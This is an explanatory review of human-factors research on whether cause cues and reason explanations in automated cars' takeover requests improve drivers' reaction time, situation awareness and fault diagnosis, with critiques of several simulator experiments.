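# Do explanations help drivers take over from an automated car? The evidence on reaction time, situation awareness and fault diagnosis

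## What happens when a car hands control back to the driver

In conditional automation, a car drives itself within set conditions, such as on a motorway in fair weather, while the person in the driver's seat may do something else. When those conditions end, the driving system signals that the person must drive again. Researchers mostly call this signal a takeover request, and engineering standards call it a request to intervene. It may consist of a chime and an icon, and it may also name the trigger, such as thick fog, or explain why the system's cameras fail in fog.

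Whether an explanation helps a driver take over depends on what happens in the few seconds around the request. A driver who has been reading must put the magazine away, look up, make sense of the road and then steer or brake, all while taking in the explanation. The explanation could also help with later takeovers, because the car will reach its limits again and a driver who knows those limits is presumably better prepared.

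### Why only Level 3 lets the driver look away

*J3016* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the human watches the road and the system and corrects it when it goes wrong. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system monitors the road and its own performance, and the human only has to be receptive, meaning able to turn her attention to an alert when it comes. SAE International compares this to noticing a ringing telephone without having been listening for it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives a shorter version in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2 "You drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and you must be available to take over.

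A Level 3 driver may look away because the system must recognise its own limits, request a takeover when it reaches one, and then keep driving for at least several seconds. A Level 2 driver can't count on any of this. The system may switch off as soon as it makes the request, or it may pass a limit without making one, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) calls a silent failure. If fog thickens, a Level 2 driver should therefore have been watching it, whereas a Level 3 driver may first learn of it from the request. The Level 3 requirements apply to the design, and a real car could fall short of them.

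### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a driver is reading a magazine while her car travels at 110 km/h on a motorway with Level 3 automation on. Researchers call the reading a secondary task, although ISO notes that the term is imprecise here because driving is no longer her primary task.

When a few wisps of fog hide the lane markings, a Level 3 system can bridge the short gap by other means, such as using a digital map or following the vehicle in front, and nothing changes inside the car. If the sensors then detect a dense bank of fog that will hide the markings for longer than the system can manage, it sounds a takeover request. It continues to steer and may slow down. The driver's time budget is the interval between the request and the point at which the car reaches the hazard or the system limit. Experiments commonly use seven seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 214 metres.

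The driver hears the chime, stops reading and looks at the road. She moves her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedal while she decides whether to brake, hold her lane or change it. Her first deliberate input is to press the brake, and the system releases control. She is now driving, though perhaps not yet well. An earlier edition of ISO's report (ISO, 2018) describes a stabilisation phase during which a driver's control of the car can be worse than their own average. If she had not responded, the system might have started a manoeuvre to stop the car safely.

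*Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* (Wintersberger, Green and Riener) distinguishes two endpoints for this sequence. A "sufficient" handover is complete when the driver is physically able to drive, and a "full" handover when the driver has also regained awareness of the situation. Most studies measure only the time to a sufficient handover. This gap matters for research on explanations, because any effect an explanation has on understanding may appear only between the two endpoints.

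### Takeover time

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, takes this definition from the standard ISO 21959 and finds that researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some use the first sign of physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel or a button press. Others use the first conscious control input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. BSI (2023), the British standards body, takes the second approach and ends the interval at a "significant intentional intervention". Wintersberger and colleagues suggest a 5% threshold for the brake.

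Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time drivers take to get physically ready barely changes from one kind of takeover to another, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A study that measures only how long drivers take to put their hands on the wheel could therefore miss any effect of an explanation on the decision that follows.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above. Mean takeover times across studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 83 metres. Liang and colleagues cite these figures as typical values from 520 cases, but each case is a mean or median rather than an individual takeover. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and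 the mean times that manufacturers have recorded on real cars tend to be shorter.

The longest mean time, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment in which the request included a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. The shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from an experiment in which drivers only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. More generally, Zhang and colleagues found shorter times when the situation was urgent, when the driver had no handheld device or visual task, and when the request used sound or vibration. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were also faster. If every participant in a test of explanations gets the plain request first and the explained one second, practice alone could therefore make the explanation look effective.

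Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times have a long right tail, and Zhang and colleagues put the mean about 12% above the median in the 14 studies that reported both. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could have been much longer than the means, and that collisions are the outliers in the distribution. A message that cut the average by a tenth of a second but confused the slowest few drivers would do more harm than good.

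### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

If the driver in the fog brakes hard one second after the chime, before checking her mirror, her takeover time is excellent, but a lorry may be about to hit her from behind.

Liang and colleagues report that drivers with short time budgets take over quickly but drive poorly, because the pressure makes them overreact. In one experiment they tabulate, the mean takeover time was 2.10 seconds with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget, but the experimenters still recommended a budget of at least seven seconds.

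Takeover quality is how well the person drives after taking over. Researchers measure it by lane keeping, braking force, crashes or the minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car ever was from an impact, assuming at each moment that nobody would change speed or course. None of these is enough alone. For instance, a driver can achieve a long, seemingly safe minimum time to collision by braking abruptly. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature but no generally accepted criterion. ISO (2020), in the second part of its report, counts both time and quality as takeover performance. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separately scores reaction time, drivers' own perception of quality and objectively measured quality.

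Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from the time budget recommended in each of ten studies. On average, 6.00 seconds remained after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so roughly two thirds of the recommended time falls after the driver has started to steer or brake. More time does not help indefinitely, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose a curve in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows and later decline, but nobody has yet fitted it to data.

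### Measuring what the driver has grasped

*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* gives Endsley's definition of situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending their meaning and projecting what they will do next. A driver in fog, for example, sees a pair of tail lights, realizes that she is closing on them, and expects the car in front to brake.

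The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to quiz the driver. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screen and asks factual questions about the scene. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* used two questions for each of Endsley's three levels. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, the experimenter asks the questions while the task continues. Both methods can affect the awareness they measure, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that the interruptions make SAGAT hard to use in real traffic.

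Eye tracking avoids the interruptions, but it records where drivers look, not what they understand. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024) compared SAGAT scores with how widely drivers spread their gaze during a simulated Level 3 takeover. The two were linearly related only in the last part, after the driver had perceived the hazard.

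Questionnaires are the easiest method and, for explanations, the most treacherous. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness on ten scales. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula for the total:

*SART score = U − (D − S)*

*U* stands for understanding of the situation, *D* for the demands on attention and *S* for the supply of attention. *U* includes ratings of the quantity and quality of the information. An explanation is information, so it can raise the score even if the driver knows no more about the road.

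### Four messages that pass for an explanation

Researchers use "explanation" for messages with quite different content. The wordings and visibility figure below are illustrations for the fog case.

| Message | In the fog | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | A chime and "Take over" | The driver must drive |
| Cause cue | "Thick fog" | What triggered the request |
| Reason explanation | "Below 50 metres' visibility the cameras cannot see the lane markings" | Why the system cannot cope with the trigger |
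| Instruction | "Slow down and stay in your lane" | What the driver should do |

SAE International's document defines a request to intervene without mentioning a cause, so a bare alert satisfies the definition and is the natural baseline. Comparing it with a message that combines a cause and an instruction doesn't isolate the effect of explaining the cause. If drivers brake sooner after "Thick fog, slow down" than after a chime, the instruction may account for the entire difference. Timing can confound the comparison too. "Fog ahead" ten seconds before the request tells drivers the cause, but it also gives them ten more seconds of warning, and a plain beep at the same moment might have helped just as much.

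A cue can convey the cause without words. In *Buzz Buzz* (2026), people played the game Fruit Ninja during automated driving while receiving touch signals about road events such as an accident or a closed road. The signals helped them identify the event in all but one scenario. The effect on situation awareness was less consistent, and for questions about what would happen next it was significant in only one scenario. *Buzz Buzz* suggests that the individual questions had too few answers to detect an effect, which may be right. But drivers can also know that there is an animal on the road without knowing where it is or which way it is heading.

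### Feeling informed and being right

Fault diagnosis means that the driver correctly identifies what the system failed at or cannot do. It differs from situation awareness, because the driver in the fog may know where every car around her is but not know that the cameras had lost the lane markings. It also differs from felt understanding, because she might give six out of seven to the statement "I understood why I had to take over" and then wrongly explain that the car cannot drive in the dark.

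Researchers can score a driver's diagnosis only if they know what caused the failure. They know this in a scripted simulator because they wrote the failure themselves, but even the engineers of a driving system that learned from data may have trouble establishing the cause. A correct answer also may not show understanding, because a driver who saw "Thick fog" on the display and later answers "fog" may only have remembered the display. A harder test is to ask about something the message left out, such as whether the system would cope with heavy spray or worn lane paint.

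This leaves two questions that an experiment can answer. The first is whether a cause cue or a reason explanation improves the takeover itself. To test this, an experimenter gives all drivers the same fog, secondary task, time budget and alert, with the alert at the same moment, and changes only whether the request includes the cause or the reason. She then compares the time to the first deliberate input, the quality of the driving that follows and the number of correct answers to factual questions about the scene. An explanation can improve one of these measures without improving the others.

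The second question is whether drivers who were told the cause or the reason are more likely than drivers who got only the alert to identify what the system failed at, and whether they can predict where it would fail next. Ratings of how well informed they felt do not measure either ability.

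## Why an explanation might help, and why it might slow the driver down

An explanation such as "thick fog" may help a driver know sooner where to look and what to do. But it may also slow her down, because she has to listen to it while she is looking and acting. Both effects can occur in a single takeover, so the experiments have to establish which is larger, and for which part of the takeover.

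A simple model of decisions helps to keep the two apart. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review which concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they respond to emergencies in manual driving, and that evidence-accumulation models describe this best. In these models, a driver gathers evidence for an action such as braking and acts once the evidence reaches a threshold. Without the random noise that full versions include, the time to the first action is

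*T = t₀ + (a − z) / v*

Here *t₀* is the time for everything except deciding (such as moving a foot to the pedal), *a* is the threshold, *z* is the evidence the driver starts with, and *v* is the rate at which more evidence comes in. An explanation could shorten *T* by raising *z* or *v*, and could lengthen it by raising *t₀* or *a*.

A made-up example shows how waiting for a cue can cancel the time it saves. If *t₀* is 0.7 seconds, *a* is 1, *z* is 0 and *v* is 0.5 per second, the driver brakes after 2.7 seconds, close to the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found. If a cause cue raises *v* to 0.7, she brakes after 2.1 seconds. But if she also waits 0.8 seconds for the cue to finish, she brakes after 2.9 seconds, later than with no cue.

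### What the driver could gain

The most obvious benefit is that the driver spends less time searching for the problem. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) proposes a system that directs the driver's gaze to the objects that matter and suggests what to do about them. For example, if there is an obstacle 100 metres ahead and dense traffic in the next lane, the display should make it obvious that the driver has to stop. This is a concept paper with no data, and the system it describes would provide much more than a cue to the cause of the takeover.

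A cue can tell the driver what to look for, but she still has to find it and judge how far away it is. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) model the first seconds after a handover using three human limitations. The simulated driver misjudges the distance to other vehicles, with an error that grows with distance up to a cap. She reacts strongly to objects that rapidly expand in her view, and her actions lag her decisions by up to two seconds. Hearing "Accident ahead" might help a real driver decide sooner, but she would still have to judge whether the last car in the queue is 60 or 90 metres away.

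An explanation could also prepare the driver to take the right action, especially when the visible scene suggests a wrong one. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone struggling in strong wind at high altitude while its camera shows a mountain. A controller who relies on the picture may climb to avoid the mountain, when the right response is to descend out of the wind.

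In one online experiment, people watched videos of drones in trouble and chose one of six responses. They chose correctly 57% of the time when a voice named the problem and the display highlighted it, 51% with highlighting alone and 49% with only beeps. The researchers tested these differences for significance only after dropping seven of the 20 scenarios. In five of those seven, many people noticed the damaged part, and so understood the cause, but still chose to land where landing was impossible.

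The third possible benefit arises when the driver can see more than one possible cause. Suppose a car requests a takeover in heavy rain, on worn lane markings, just before roadworks. If the roadworks triggered the request, she may have to change lanes, but if the markings did, she should probably stay in her lane and steer. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* that several apparent triggers at once can make drivers hesitate. A cause cue would identify the actual trigger in two or three words.

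### What it could cost

Listening takes time, and a driver may wait for a message to end before acting. Walch, Lange and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomous Driving*, had 30 people watch videos in a simulator while the car drove itself at 80 km/h towards a bank of fog. Drivers took longer to touch the wheel when a two-second "Caution: fog" alert came before the request to take over than when the request came alone. However, the researchers timed drivers from the first warning, which was apparently the fog alert, so the measured time included two seconds before the request. The result is therefore weak evidence that the words themselves slowed anyone down.

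Taking in an explanation also competes with watching the road and deciding what to do. A driver who reads a text display for one second at 80 km/h covers 22 metres without seeing the road. Speech leaves her eyes free, but understanding it takes thought that she also needs to work out whether the next lane is clear.

The driver may also stop to check what she has heard. According to *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), most explanations of what an automated car will do next are based on the implicit assumption that the car has perceived the scene correctly. A driver who doesn't share that assumption may look for the fog before she acts on the word "fog", and she may keep looking if the hazard is around a bend. In the model above, she has raised her threshold, which is sensible if the system is often wrong but wastes time if it rarely is.

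Finally, an explanation may be redundant when the road already shows the driver why she must act. It can then slow her response and can hardly speed it up. The drivers in the fog experiment touched the wheel sooner when a broken-down car stood just inside the fog than when there was no hazard, and they could recognise that car shortly before the first warning. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites a similar finding, that drivers took over faster when they had to change lanes than when they had to keep their lane, and attributes it to the scene's richer cues and greater apparent urgency.

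### How long a message lasts on the road

At 80 km/h a car covers about 22 metres a second, so it travels 222 metres in a time budget of 10 seconds. A four-second message takes up 89 of those metres. The table assumes speech at 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. It uses the fog messages from the previous section and a 35-word explanation, a length used in one simulator experiment.

| Message | Words | Duration | Distance at 80 km/h | Left of a 10 s budget |
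|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thick fog" | 2 | 0.8 s | 18 m | 9.2 s |
| "Below 50 metres' visibility the cameras cannot see the lane markings" | 11 | 4.4 s | 98 m | 5.6 s |
| A 35-word explanation | 35 | 14 s | 311 m | None |

The car would reach the fog before the voice had spoken the last 10 words of the longest message. Faster speech doesn't solve the problem. Gundappa's team used a synthetic voice that spoke a 12-word sentence in 3.2 seconds, or 225 words a minute. At that rate, 35 words still take more than nine seconds.

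Cutting words saves less time than one might expect. The same team cut the 12-word sentence to four words, "Strong wind! High altitude!", but the message still took 2.1 seconds. People given such fragments answered no faster than those given full sentences, and if anything slightly less accurately. But nobody could answer until the message had ended, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether listening delays an answer.

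### When an explanation can still change the first reaction

Let *R* be the moment at which the driver would have acted without an explanation, *w* the moment at which she has heard the informative word, and *d* the time she needs to turn that word into a movement, all measured from the start of the request. The explanation can speed up her first reaction only if

*w + d < R*

If a half-second chime is followed by the words "thick fog", a driver has heard the cue by 1.3 seconds. If we assume that she needs another half a second (*d*) before she can act on it, she can act from 1.8 seconds. A driver who would otherwise have braked at 2.7 seconds could then brake at most 0.9 seconds sooner. Drivers in the fog experiment took 1.7 seconds on average to move their hands to the wheel, so the cue would come too late to affect a typical move.

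The 11-word explanation ends 4.9 seconds after the request begins, when the average driver has already braked or steered. It can still help the driver decide whether to change lanes and how far to slow down, because 5.1 seconds and 113 metres of the approach remain. "Visibility" is the fourth word, and she hears it by 2.1 seconds, just early enough to affect her first reaction. If the sentence gave the same information but opened with the cameras and ended with the visibility, she would hear about the visibility too late for it to affect that reaction.

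Slow drivers have more time to use an explanation. A driver who would have taken six seconds to react can hear all 11 words first, so a message might help the slowest drivers without changing the median reaction time. The inequality limits only the benefit, so an explanation that comes too late to speed up the first reaction can still delay it if the driver waits for the sentence to finish.

An explanation that ends before the request escapes this limit altogether, though it also gives the driver an earlier warning.

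### Situation awareness and spare capacity

If explanations work by improving situation awareness, they should help only with the parts of a takeover that depend on it. Liang, Calvert, van Lint and two other researchers examined which parts do in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They compared awareness with spare capacity, which they define as what a driver feels capable of minus what the task demands.

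In one simulator study, 57 drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway. Seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene, it beeped three times and displayed a text alert, and the driver had to take over and change lanes. The study varied the traffic density and the difficulty of the memory task, and produced 466 usable takeovers.

The researchers trained machine-learning models to predict each performance measure from drivers' characteristics, such as age and experience. They then added measures of awareness or spare capacity and recorded how much the typical prediction error fell.

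| Predicted measure | Fall in error with awareness added | Fall in error with spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the manual-mode button | 9.2% | Not significant |
| Time to look back at the road | 9.7% | Not significant |
| Time to the first conscious steering or pedal input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | Not significant | 10.0% |
| Hardest braking | Not significant | 13.1% |
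| Minimum time to collision | Not significant | Not significant |

Awareness mainly predicted drivers' reflexive responses. Spare capacity mattered more for their deliberate responses and for how smoothly they drove, and adding awareness to a model of takeover time that already included spare capacity did not significantly improve it. Neither predicted how close the car came to a collision. *When Context Dominates* (2026) also lists perceived spare capacity among the predictors of how long drivers need to regain control.

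Spare capacity predicts takeover performance, but this is weak evidence that it improves performance, because the measures of spare capacity may partly describe the performance they predict. Drivers rated their own capability after each takeover, so someone who had just braked hard may have rated herself lower because of it. Several gaze measures, such as the time spent looking at the mirrors, were also taken during the takeover.

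The experiment did not vary the explanation, so any conclusion about explanations is an inference. The gaze measures of awareness came from the 30 seconds before the request, and drivers' own ratings of how alert they had been beforehand best predicted a quick button press. An explanation that arrives with the request is too late to change either. It could still affect the driver's spare mental capacity. A short message such as "Thick fog" might save her from working out what is wrong, while a long sentence would add to the demands on her when she has the least capacity to spare. If so, a short cue is more likely to make the driving smoother than to make the driver's hands move faster.

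### What, why and how certain

The best-known theory of what an automated system should tell its operator comes from military research. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide the information into three levels: the system's current and planned actions, the reasons for them, and a prediction of what will happen, with its degree of certainty. In the fog example, the first level could be "take over", the second the sentence about the cameras and the lane markings, and the third an estimate that the system will lose the lane in 10 seconds.

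Unlike Endsley's levels of awareness, these three do not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a time-sensitive situation an operator may need only the first and the third. If so, the second, the reason, is the first thing to drop from a takeover request. They also expect workload to rise with the amount of information. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022), an online study with 340 people, found that trust was highest, but workload was also higher, when explanations covered the meaning of the scene. However, nobody in that study had to take over.

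*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that the model's approach improved operators' performance in simulations, but the operators were directing military robots and unmanned vehicles, not driving. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies the model to cars. For the third level, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, cites evidence that drivers who know the car is uncertain are better prepared to take over. Here too, a display that shows this uncertainty also warns drivers earlier.

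### Predictions

- A short cause cue will change the average time to the first steering or pedal input by less than a second, in either direction, and will hardly affect how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel.
- A full reason explanation that starts with the request will not speed up the typical first input, and will delay it if drivers wait for the end. Any benefit will appear in the later choice of lane and speed, or among the slowest drivers.
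- The benefit will be largest when the cause is invisible or when several causes are visible, and close to zero when the driver can plainly see it.
- The cost will grow with longer messages, shorter time budgets and denser traffic.
- If the cue works by directing the search, drivers will look at the hazard sooner and answer more questions about it correctly. They may do worse on questions about everything else, such as the lorry behind.

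## Simulator experiments that add a reason to the takeover request

The most direct test of these predictions is to give some drivers a reason with the takeover request, give others the request alone, and time both groups' takeovers. Few researchers have done this. Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021), in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, searched for experiments from 2013 to 2020 that varied the display, sound or vibration used to make the request and timed the takeover. They found 25, all in driving simulators, and classed only two as tests of additional explanations.

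In one of those two, by van den Beukel and colleagues, the added explanation was an icon of hands holding a steering wheel, which shows a driver what to do but not why. The 37 drivers, who had been reading or watching a video, took over after an average of 4.32 seconds when they heard only a sound and 4.88 seconds when the icon also appeared, perhaps because they needed time to interpret it.

Kim and colleagues also tallied the effects of all the interfaces. Takeover times were significantly shorter in 17 cases, significantly longer in three and not significantly different in eight (which makes 28, although the review gives the total as 27). The tally includes interfaces as different as seat vibration and lane-change arrows, and Kim and colleagues counted an interface as faster even if only one of two time measures fell significantly. The tally therefore can't show whether giving drivers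 a reason helps, so the individual experiments matter more.

### "An accident ahead"

*Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking gain in speed. Its 31 drivers were 22.6 years old on average and had held a licence for an average of just over two years. The simulated car drove itself at 40 to 55 km/h along an empty highway, on a clear summer day, towards a traffic accident. Drivers received one of four messages when the car was 103 metres from the accident. The researchers treated this distance as a time budget of seven seconds. Two messages stated a benefit ("Slowing down = fewer collisions") and two warned that failing to slow down would mean more collisions. Only one message in each pair mentioned the accident, beginning with "An accident ahead".

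Each driver made four drives, one with each message, in random order. Takeover time was measured until the driver began to steer or brake. It averaged about 2.54 seconds for "Slowing down = fewer collisions", and adding "An accident ahead" cut it by 0.88 seconds (p = .02), in which a car at 55 km/h travels 13 metres. Takeover time did not differ significantly between messages that stressed the benefit of slowing down and messages that warned of more collisions without it, but drivers found the warnings more irritating.

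If three words reliably saved 0.88 seconds, every manufacturer should add them. But this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

The researchers gave the drivers no secondary task and told them to do nothing except drive, so the drivers could presumably watch the road while the automation was on. A Level 3 driver who is reading has to find the hazard after the request. The experiment can't show whether a cause cue would save her more time than it saved these drivers or would come while she is still putting the magazine away.

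The message without the cause was also an odd takeover request. "Slowing down = fewer collisions" sounds like a road-safety slogan and doesn't make clear that the driver must act now. Drivers may have needed an extra second to realise that it was a request. If so, "An accident ahead" helped by alerting drivers, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding a cause to a request they already recognise.

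Worse, the two conditions also differed in braking. When the message left out the accident, the experimenter pressed the brake at the same moment, to imitate a safety system that slows the car automatically. A driver whose car is already slowing has more time and less reason to hurry, so the braking could account for some or all of the 0.88 seconds. A fair comparison required braking in both conditions or in neither.

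The statistics raise a further doubt. Thirty-one people driving four times each produce 124 takeovers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues estimated three quantities from them (an average, the effect of the cause and the effect of the framing), which leaves 121 residual degrees of freedom, exactly the number in their table. That is what an analysis of 124 unrelated drivers would give. A paired comparison, which sets each driver's times with the cause against her own times without it, would have 30. The standard error points the same way. With a residual variance of 4.58 and 62 takeovers in each condition, the formula for independent observations gives

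*√(4.58/62 + 4.58/62) = 0.38 seconds*

which is the published figure. The paper states that the analysis took repeated measures into account, but these numbers suggest that it treated the takeovers as independent.

Because of this mistake, the p-value of .02 could be too high or too low. If some drivers were consistently quick and others consistently slow, comparing each driver with herself would have removed that variation and strengthened the evidence. If giving the cause helped a few drivers enormously and the rest not at all, the same comparison would have weakened it.

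The variance also implies a standard deviation of 2.1 seconds, which is larger than the average takeover time when the request included the cause. Since nobody can take over before the request, some drivers must have been very slow. If the times had been normally distributed with that spread, almost a fifth would have been negative. A few very slow drivers in the condition without the cause could therefore have produced much of the difference, and medians would have been more informative.

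### When speech repeats the display

The other explanation experiment in the Delft review gave drivers far more time. In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues (2017) put 17 people in a moving simulator of a car that drove itself at 130 km/h. The drivers read magazine articles, and the experimenter told them to expect questions about the content. Then yellow lane markings appeared ahead beside the white ones, as they do at German roadworks, and the system might follow the wrong ones. Drivers had 20 seconds before the car reached the yellow markings.

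Each participant made two drives, with one takeover in each. On one drive they heard two short tones. On the other they heard the same tones and a woman's voice saying, in German, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon", which lasted 3.5 seconds. The table gives the average time from the first announcement.

| Action | Tones only | Tones and speech | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
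| First look at the road | 1.29 s | 1.42 s | No |
| A hand on the wheel | 7.84 s | 5.66 s | Yes |
| Magazine away, both hands free | 9.12 s | 6.13 s | Yes |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s | 8.26 s | No |

This pattern fits the timing argument in the previous section. Drivers looked up long before the voice had finished, so the words couldn't have made them look up sooner. They reached for the wheel about two seconds after the sentence ended, by which time they had heard the full message and could act on it. But the result contradicts the prediction that a cue will hardly change how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel. That prediction assumed that reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. With 20 seconds to spare, it is a deliberate step that drivers can delay, for example to finish reading a paragraph.

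Forster and colleagues compared hearing the message with having to read it. Drivers got the reason in both conditions, because a head-up display on the windscreen showed a symbol and a text box announcing the same problem as the voice. The result therefore doesn't show that the reason helped. The spoken sentence also combined a cause ("unclear lane ahead") with an instruction ("please take over soon"), and the researchers leave open which part helped.

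The difference between speech and tones also depended on which came first. Drivers who heard only tones on their first drive were much faster on the second, when they also heard speech, while drivers who started with speech were about equally fast on both. Forster and colleagues suggest that speech on the first drive taught people what the display meant, so they no longer needed speech on the second. Practice could produce a similar pattern. If drivers get faster simply by repeating the task, practice would add to the benefit of speech for those who started with tones and cancel it for those who started with speech. Under either account speech helps somewhat, but its benefit may last only until the driver has learned the display.

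One driver in the tones-only condition switched off the automation while still holding the magazine and didn't put it down until 25.3 seconds after the announcement. That value raises the condition's average time to free the hands by about a second. The study also didn't measure how well people drove afterwards, because the situation required neither hard braking nor swerving. Sixteen of the 17 drivers preferred the version with speech, and the other thought the speech might become annoying if it came too often.

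### Naming the place or naming the threat

When drivers get a four-second warning, the content of a cue can matter more than its length. Wright, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Effective cues for accelerating young drivers' time to transfer control* by randomly assigning 57 young drivers to five groups. In four groups, the car drove itself while the driver looked away from the road and did an unrelated task. These drivers heard a cue about four seconds before a latent hazard (one that might be about to appear). The cue could be general ("take over control"), describe surroundings where a hazard was likely ("crosswalk ahead") or identify the threat. The fifth group drove manually and heard no cue. All groups met the same six hazards.

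The researchers recorded where drivers looked, their speed, how much it varied and how hard they accelerated or braked. Drivers who heard about the surroundings were more likely to slow down than those who heard a general cue or those who heard what the threat was. In general, the drivers who glanced towards the hazard were the ones who slowed down.

The more exact description of the danger helped less. A plausible explanation is that a driver who is told about a crosswalk can find it immediately, and is then looking at the place where a pedestrian might step out. If she is told instead about a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked van, she has to search the whole scene for something she can't yet see. This supports the idea that a cue works by directing the driver's search, and it suggests that a takeover request should name something she can already see.

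This evidence is limited because each group had only about 11 people and the outcome was a tendency to slow down, which is a sensible precaution but not the same as avoiding a crash. The message "Crosswalk ahead" also describes the road but not what the automation can't do, so a driver could respond to it perfectly without knowing why she had to take over.

### Better decisions without faster reactions

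In all the experiments above, the right response was fairly obvious once the driver had noticed the problem. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019), drivers had to decide whether to change lanes or brake. The 25 drivers played *Angry Birds* on a tablet while the car drove itself at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane of a two-lane highway. When the car was 12 seconds from hitting a slow vehicle ahead, such as a tractor, the seat vibrated. A group of fast cars was then approaching from behind in the left lane. In half the takeovers the group was about 165 metres back, which left the driver room to pull out safely. In the other half it was 50 metres back, so the driver had to brake and wait for it to pass.

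The researchers compared four versions of the request, each of which included the same vibration:

- *Vibration alone* served as the baseline.
- *A sphere* on the windscreen view highlighted the slow vehicle.
- *A carpet* showed whether the next lane was free, with a green surface if it was and a red barrier between the lanes if it wasn't.
- *An arrow* showed what to do. It was green and pointed left for a lane change, or red and pointed backwards for braking.

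Every driver used all four and made six takeovers with each. The first four columns of results come from takeovers with room to pull out, and the last from takeovers without it. The times are medians.

| Display | First steering input | Crossed into the next lane | Braked unnecessarily | Pulled out in time | Waited when the lane was occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration alone | 2.01 s | 6.97 s | 12.0% | 96.0% | 77.3% |
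| Sphere | 2.34 s | 6.65 s | 33.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Carpet | 2.06 s | 5.54 s | 2.7% | 100% | 85.3% |
| Arrow | 2.13 s | 5.54 s | 6.7% | 100% | 84.0% |

None of the displays made drivers look up, reach for the wheel or start steering significantly sooner. But with the carpet or the arrow, they crossed into the next lane about 1.4 seconds earlier than with the vibration alone. They saved all of that time after first moving the wheel, while deciding whether the gap was big enough. The car was closing on the slow vehicle at 52 km/h, so a driver who held her speed would have started overtaking with about 21 metres more room.

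An experimenter who measured only takeover time would have concluded that all the displays were useless. A display can help drivers make a better decision without speeding up their first response, or the reverse.

The sphere is the closest of the four to an explanation, because it marks the cause of the request. With it, drivers braked unnecessarily almost three times as often as they did with the vibration alone, and they more often missed a safe chance to pull out. The slow vehicle was in plain view, so highlighting it gave them no useful information, and they may have read the highlight as a sign of danger. The displays that helped were the carpet, which showed whether the next lane was free, and the arrow, which was an instruction. Eriksson and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for guidance and, if anything, evidence against marking a visible cause.

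Reaction times for first looking and steering didn't change between the displays, but brake reaction times did when the next lane was occupied. The median was 3.56 seconds with the vibration and 3.04 seconds with the arrow. The researchers tested the lane-change times for significance but report no such test for the percentages of correct decisions. In the braking scenario, the difference between vibration and carpet was six takeovers out of 75. Drivers had also studied pictures of each display beforehand, and the displays were always right. Even so, about one takeover in seven went wrong with the red barrier in view.

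The arrow may also have had a drawback. When the next lane was occupied, drivers with the arrow turned their heads less about 70 metres after the request than drivers with only the vibration. They may not have needed to check the lane, or they may have been staring at the arrow. Either behaviour would be dangerous if the arrow were wrong.

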